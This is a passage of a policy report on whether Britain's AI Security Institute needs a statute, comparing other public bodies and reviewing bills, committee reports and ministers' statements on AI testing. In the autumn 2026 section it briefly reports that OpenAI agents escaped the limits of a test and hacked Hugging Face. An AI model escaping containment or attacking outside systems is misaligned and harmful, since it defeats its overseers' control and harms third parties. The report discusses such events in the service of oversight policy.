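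ARIA's tolerance of failure is poorly suited to AISI's evaluations. ARIA can justify its spending even if nine out of ten projects fail. But if AISI tests ten models and wrongly reports that one of them cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the nine correct results do little to make up for the error. It would be sensible to tolerate failure in AISI's grants for alignment research, where many ideas will not work, and keep testing under ordinary standards of care.

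ARIA's exclusion from freedom of information law would be the worst feature for AISI to copy. Exemptions in the law already protect most of AISI's sensitive material, so excluding the institute completely would mainly hide ordinary matters, such as how it chose a contractor or whether a minister asked for a report to be delayed. People have to trust AISI's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, which strengthens their claim to see how the institute is run.

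The parts of ARIA's model that would help AISI most are control over its own announcements and a chief executive whom ministers cannot choose or easily remove. Neither would prevent AISI from doing urgent work for the government. Officials would probably consult AISI less, but this effect is hard to estimate from ARIA's experience because ARIA has never had AISI's role in daily policy advice.

### A statute that followed quickly

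A public body can start inside a department and gain a statutory basis soon afterwards, as the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) did. The chancellor, George Osborne, set up the OBR within the Treasury in May 2010 to produce the government's official economic forecasts. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act, which gave it that statutory basis, received Royal Assent in March 2011.

The temporary arrangement caused trouble almost at once. That summer the OBR released some employment forecasts earlier than planned, so the prime minister was able to use them in the Commons. Budd denied that there had been political interference, but it was hard to convince people of this while the OBR was housed in the Treasury.

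The Act gave the OBR discretion over how it does its job and, in section 9, a right of access to the government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. Ministers still set the economic policies that the OBR has to analyse. This arrangement is closer to what a testing institute might need than ARIA's freedom to choose its own subjects.

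The OBR got its Act quickly because it was created to be independent. Voters and investors suspected that earlier chancellors had adjusted the forecasts, and Osborne wanted forecasts they would believe. AISI's founders wanted technical expertise inside government, so they had much less reason to hurry a bill through Parliament.

### A statute that never came

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the November 2017 Budget to advise on the use of data and AI. The centre began work inside the culture department with a board of outside experts. In 2018 ministers said they intended to give it an independent statutory footing, but the legislation never followed.

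The centre was supposed to gain independence, but no Act followed. It later became part of DSIT, and its outside advisory board ended in September 2023, while the AI taskforce was hiring its first researchers in the same department. In February 2024 DSIT renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

Starting inside a department allowed the centre to publish useful work without waiting for Parliament, but it also meant that ministers could postpone the bill indefinitely without interrupting that work. The OBR's temporary form damaged its public credibility, which gave the government a reason to act, whereas the centre's worked well enough for ministers to leave it alone.

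### An enforcer inside the executive

The European AI Office has strong powers but is not a separate body. The European Commission, the EU's executive, established it by a decision in January 2024 as part of its department for digital policy. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, references to the Office count as references to the Commission, so the Office's powers legally belong to the Commission.

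Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

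AISI would be in a similar position if Parliament gave its ministers powers over developers. A drawback of this arrangement is that, as at the European AI Office, teams that promote the use of AI and teams that supervise it would report to the same political leaders. Those leaders may want investment from the companies they have the power to fine.

### A unit inside a statutory agency

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now in the Commerce Department. Congress created NIST by statute in 1901, but the department set up the AI institute by its own decision in November 2023, so the unit has no statute of its own.

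Being part of a long-established agency, NIST, did little to protect the unit's identity. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its present name, which dropped the word "safety", and put more weight on standards, national security and American competitiveness. Peter Kyle had removed the same word from AISI's name less than four months earlier.

Several members of Congress have tried to give CAISI a basis in statute. A Senate committee approved one such bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an Act establishing CAISI or given it the power to demand models. Its testing still depends on agreements with developers.

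Placing AISI inside a larger statutory body would therefore give it little protection by itself. Unless the Act named the institute, the head of the larger body could rename, shrink or close it, much as a minister can now.

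## Proposals to put the institute or its powers into law

In 2024 Labour promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, and Peter Kyle planned to move the institute out of his department. By early December 2026 neither had happened. A cyber-security bill that ministers began for other reasons has come closer to creating a legal power to test AI models than anything that followed from either plan.

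### What became of the 2024 promises

In February 2024, while in opposition, Kyle told the BBC that Labour would replace the companies' voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code requiring them to share their test data with the government. Labour's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

The wording became weaker once Labour took office. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

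Kyle was more definite that November, when he told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding, and that he would turn the institute into an arm's-length body. He presented the two plans together, though Parliament could have enacted either without the other.

In January 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations that Matt Clifford had written for ministers, and accepted his recommendation to keep supporting the institute and expand it. Ministers were still promising to consult on a bill, but by June Kyle had postponed the narrow bill he had described in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. The broader bill did not appear either, and Kyle left the department in September.

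The promise to support the institute was kept more fully than the promise to legislate. The institute received a four-year budget, but the funding is flat at £60 million a year, which is hard to call an expansion. The institute has not become an arm's-length body, and the companies' agreements are still voluntary.

Ministers' written answers in 2025 show a shift from the manifesto. In July, under the heading AI Security Institute, Feryal Clark wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". The medicines regulator might then check an AI tool that a hospital uses, but nobody would regulate the underlying model. Baroness Lloyd repeated the principle in October and listed data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply. Both ministers said "most", which left room for the exception the manifesto had promised for the most powerful models,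 but neither mentioned it.

### Pressure for a law in autumn 2026

MPs returned to the subject after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

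Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, also wrote to Narayan about regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before.

He was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, as saying that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim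 from the owners, which is different from a ban.

Narayan's argument would do little to help AISI even if he were right about copyright, because it concerns models that companies train in Britain. The institute's problem is getting access to models they train in the United States.

Officials were no more definite at the October hearing where Henry de Zoete gave evidence. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said they had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

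### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss it as an opposition attack. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
- no statutory powers to obtain models;
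- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- inadequate liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

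On access, the committee reasoned that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible but did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release or that a company would disclose an incident. The interruption of September 2026 had shown this two months earlier.

AISI also lacks the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and a right to test models would not give it that power. AISI could test a model and find it dangerous, and the company could still release it.

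The first gap in the list matters because a power to stop needs a standard to apply. AISI can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack on a company network. Deciding whether three successes in ten is too many means judging how much risk the country should accept. People in the field do not agree on such judgements. The Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee leaves that judgement to the government, so AISI would supply the evidence without having to decide.

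The committee proposed that five approaches might have to work together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could affect AISI even if the Act never named it. A court would have to decide what a careful developer does, and a company that had refused to let the institute test its model might struggle to justify the refusal.

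The committee's position contains some tension, because a badly designed law could damage either of the things it wants to protect, the companies' cooperation and AISI's ability to recruit. The committee also accepts that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and has called for evidence on a global convention in 2027.

By convention, governments reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is not due until mid-January 2027. The closest to a response so far is an exchange at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said that the prime minister's four principles echoed his own committee's report. Burnham said that independent experts could check developers' work and be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". He also said that some people in the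 labs had told him intervention was needed. Embedding experts would go well beyond testing by appointment, and it would need either the companies' consent or a legal right of entry.

Burnham did not turn this into a promise to legislate. The next day, Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws" and that Labour was still refusing to commit to any laws.

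### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's one relevant bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The Prime Minister's Office says organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules.

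Ministers added AI to the bill late. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that he was considering how the bill could cover the risk of losing control of AI, for instance through near-miss reporting. The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help explain how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

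One critic, Smith (2026), argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Ministers could then impose sanctions on a company that refused. The power would reach AI developers through the supply chain. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the law.

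Smith wrote to oppose the clause, so she stressed how far it could go, while the government stressed that its aims were modest. Both accounts can be accurate, because much depends on the later regulations. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, since ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and she expected peers and MPs to have only one real chance to examine it.

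If the clause becomes law in the form she describes, it will give the state a statutory power over AI developers without changing AISI's status. AISI's staff could use the power on behalf of ministers where ministers hold it. Energy or health regulators that hold it would probably have to ask AISI for help, because few of them employ anyone who can test a frontier model.

However, the clause would be a poor substitute for a general right of access. It seems to depend on an essential service using the model, so it might not apply until after release. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States.

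MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, the government was still promising to pass the bill and to table a further amendment on whether it should cover the government's own services.

### The case against legislating alone

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest statement yet of the government's position. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, saying Britain might lose access to them. He told the BBC that no single country could deal with the matter with its own law, according to Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026).

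Some evidence supports his worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The figure was 11% in the European Union, which has its own AI law. But the EU also has strict rules on data and digital markets, so its AI law may explain only part of the four-point difference. Companies also delayed or withheld releases in the UK even though it had no such law, so a lack of AI legislation does not guarantee prompt access.

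Reynolds's argument that no country can sensibly legislate alone is also in tension with the Cyber Bill clause that could apply to developers abroad. Ministers could reply that the clause covers essential services, while he was talking about testing every advanced model before release. The difference is real, but a developer deciding whether to sell in Britain might not care much which law created the risk of a penalty.

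The alternative is an international agreement, which is slow and depends on the countries where the developers are based. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using Britain's G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but says the United States and China must support them. Britain could pass a law while it negotiated, which might make its negotiators more credible but might also annoy the government whose agreement it most needs.

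### Four designs

Most of the proposals amount to one of four arrangements, though few of their supporters have set out a full design.

| Design | Who supports something like it | What an Act would need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reynolds; Narayan, for now | No Act needed |
| Statutory body for research only | Kyle in November 2024, alongside duties on companies | A legal identity, a purpose, a board, funding, control over publication, and the transfer of staff and contracts |
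| Institute with access powers | Ed Newton-Rex, who wants mandatory independent testing | A definition of the models covered, a duty to provide them, time limits, confidentiality and penalties |
| Separate regulator advised by the institute | The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a new oversight body | A regulator, a safety standard, power to stop a release, appeals, and a right to AISI's findings |

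### Leaving the institute as it is

Keeping the present arrangement requires no parliamentary time, and the prime minister can keep asking for advice at a day's notice. But a minister could still change the institute's remit in a speech or close it without a vote, and the White House could interrupt its access again.

Narayan has argued from history that capability should come before law. In his October speech, he recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He is right that a law is of little use without people who can enforce it, and AISI gives Britain a better start than those four inspectors did. But his example also weakens his argument, because an Act of Parliament created the inspectorate and let its inspectors enter the mills, while AISI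 has experts but no right of entry.

The present arrangement may also be hard to keep if AISI ends up running a permanent emergency service for incidents involving AI agents, because an Act would probably then be expected under the 1932 concordat.

### The Cabinet Office's three tests

Before moving AISI out of the department, ministers would have to justify creating a new arm's-length body. A proposal normally has to pass at least one of three Cabinet Office tests: the function is technical and needs outside expertise, it has to be carried out with absolute political impartiality, or facts or figures have to be established independently of ministers.

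AISI easily passes the test of technical function. Very few civil servants could do its work, and most of its researchers came from companies or universities. But this does not mean the institute has to leave the department, because the department hired those people itself.

Political impartiality is a weaker reason to put the institute into law as it is now. Ministers have a legitimate interest in which dangers it studies first, and nobody expects complete neutrality from a team that also helps them prepare for a summit. The case would be stronger if the institute could block a product. A decision to stop one company's model while ministers were seeking investment from a rival would have to be impartial, and the public would have to be able to see that it was.

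The strongest argument for legislation is the need to establish facts independently. Ministers use the institute's measurements to justify budgets, warn the public and put pressure on other countries. People outside government have to take many of those measurements on trust, because the tests use secret questions or unreleased models. If a minister could have a result toned down, even the accurate results would lose some of their value. Much the same problem led the Treasury to give up control of its economic forecasts.

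AISI would therefore probably qualify. Ministers would still have to show that no simpler option would work, and they could reasonably argue that a published rule against changing test results would solve most of the problem without a new public body.

### An Act for a research institute

An Act covering only the institute's research would fix its purpose in law and make it harder to close. If the Act also made AISI a separate legal person, AISI could sign its own contracts, and its grants would no longer depend on which minister's title appears in the Science and Technology Act. The drafters would need to specify who appoints the chair, when ministers may order a test, and who decides what to publish. Without clear terms on publication, the Act would protect the organisation but change its independence little.

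Parliament could take a smaller step that Kyle did not propose. It could establish AISI by statute and give it a duty to assess advanced models, but leave it in the Cabinet Office, staffed by civil servants. This would prevent ministers from closing the institute on their own authority or changing its remit in a speech. It would also avoid most of the disruption of moving the institute, but ministers would still be in charge of its staff.

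The usual objection to either version is that legislation would take too long. The Cyber Bill shows how long even a fairly popular measure can take. Ministers announced it in the King's Speech of July 2024, introduced it in November 2025 and had not finished the process by the end of November 2026, more than 28 months after the announcement. Most of that time passed before the bill reached Parliament.

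However, delay matters less for AISI than it did for ARIA, because the institute already exists and could keep testing while Parliament debated. A more serious problem would be that its managers had to plan a transfer of staff, security systems and contracts on top of their ordinary work. Some specialists on two-year contracts might leave before they knew who their next employer would be.

The risk of losing ministers' attention is a stronger objection. A separate institute would probably see fewer unfinished drafts and would have to compete with other outside bodies for the prime minister's time. A formal right to advise ministers would help a little, but legislation can't make them interested. The version that leaves AISI in the Cabinet Office avoids most of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it if permanence is the main concern.

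Neither version would give AISI access to any more models. A research-only Act would leave the problem of September 2026 unsolved.

### A power to demand models

An Act on access would have to define which models it covers, which is difficult. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a threshold is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would target the risk more directly, but somebody would have to test each model first to find out whether the Act covered it.

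Any number in the Act would also soon be out of date. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold during a year of parliamentary debate. Parliament could let ministers update the definition by regulations, as ministers plan to do for the AI parts of the Cyber Bill, but MPs would then be approving a power without knowing exactly whom it would affect.

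The duty would need a time limit for the institute as well as the developer. If the law had barred companies from releasing a model in Britain until AISI had finished testing it, the 2026 pause in high-risk cyber tests would have delayed every affected launch while the institute repaired its laboratory. A sensible Act would let the company release the model if AISI missed its deadline, perhaps with an exception for serious danger.

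Leaving AISI in the Cabinet Office and giving the department's ministers such a power would be quicker than also creating a new public body. The institute would no longer rely on companies' goodwill, at least for models within British jurisdiction, but the change would worsen the existing conflict between testing companies' models and courting those companies.

The objection that scientists would become enforcers is strongest here. A company's engineers can now show AISI an unfinished safeguard and ask for help breaking it. If the same researchers could fine the company for what they found, its lawyers would want to attend such meetings. Some researchers would also dislike the change because they joined to study AI, not to gather evidence for a penalty.

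The law on air accidents suggests a way to avoid this problem. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a unit of the Department for Transport, and its inspectors have legal powers to enter premises, take evidence and question witnesses. They investigate to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority, a separate regulator, handles enforcement. Witness statements to the investigators normally stay confidential unless a court orders their disclosure.

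Parliament could similarly give AISI the power to obtain models, and to punish people only for refusing to provide them. The comparison is imperfect because air accident investigators mostly arrive after a crash, when the public interest in the facts is obvious, while AISI would be asking for a valuable product that had not yet done any harm. But the investigators' example shows that a unit inside a ministry can hold strong powers of access without becoming the industry's regulator.

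### A separate regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, asked for the largest change in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. The committee's 20 recommendations would also give developers a duty of due diligence and ban systems that infer people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

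This committee began with concerns about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, so the regulator it proposed would cover much more than frontier safety. AISI could advise on only part of that work. The institute knows a great deal about cyberattacks and loss of control, but ministers removed bias from its remit in 2025. A regulator judging whether a recruitment system treated women fairly would need to find that expertise elsewhere.

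A separate regulator would best answer the objection about scientists, because AISI would only test models and leave regulatory decisions to the regulator. It would also take decisions about individual companies away from the ministers who court them. But it would probably take the longest to set up, and it would need some of the same specialists that AISI already struggles to pay.

If a regulator stopped a release because of an AISI test, the company would challenge the test, which would draw the institute into the dispute. The company's lawyers might ask for the questions, the scoring and every failed run, some of which would be secret. AISI's researchers would have to prepare their work with an appeal in mind, making it slower and perhaps more cautious.

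The design also makes AISI's position within government more important, because a regulator independent of ministers would be relying on evidence from a team that ministers control. If ministers could delay an awkward finding or keep it from the regulator, the regulator's independence would be of little use. The Act would need to give the regulator a right to receive AISI's results directly, and it would then be natural for Parliament to protect the institute's control over those results as well.

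A strong British regulator could order a company to stop selling a model to customers in Britain, and the company might obey, but the regulator could not recall an open-weight model that a developer in another country had already put online for anyone to download.
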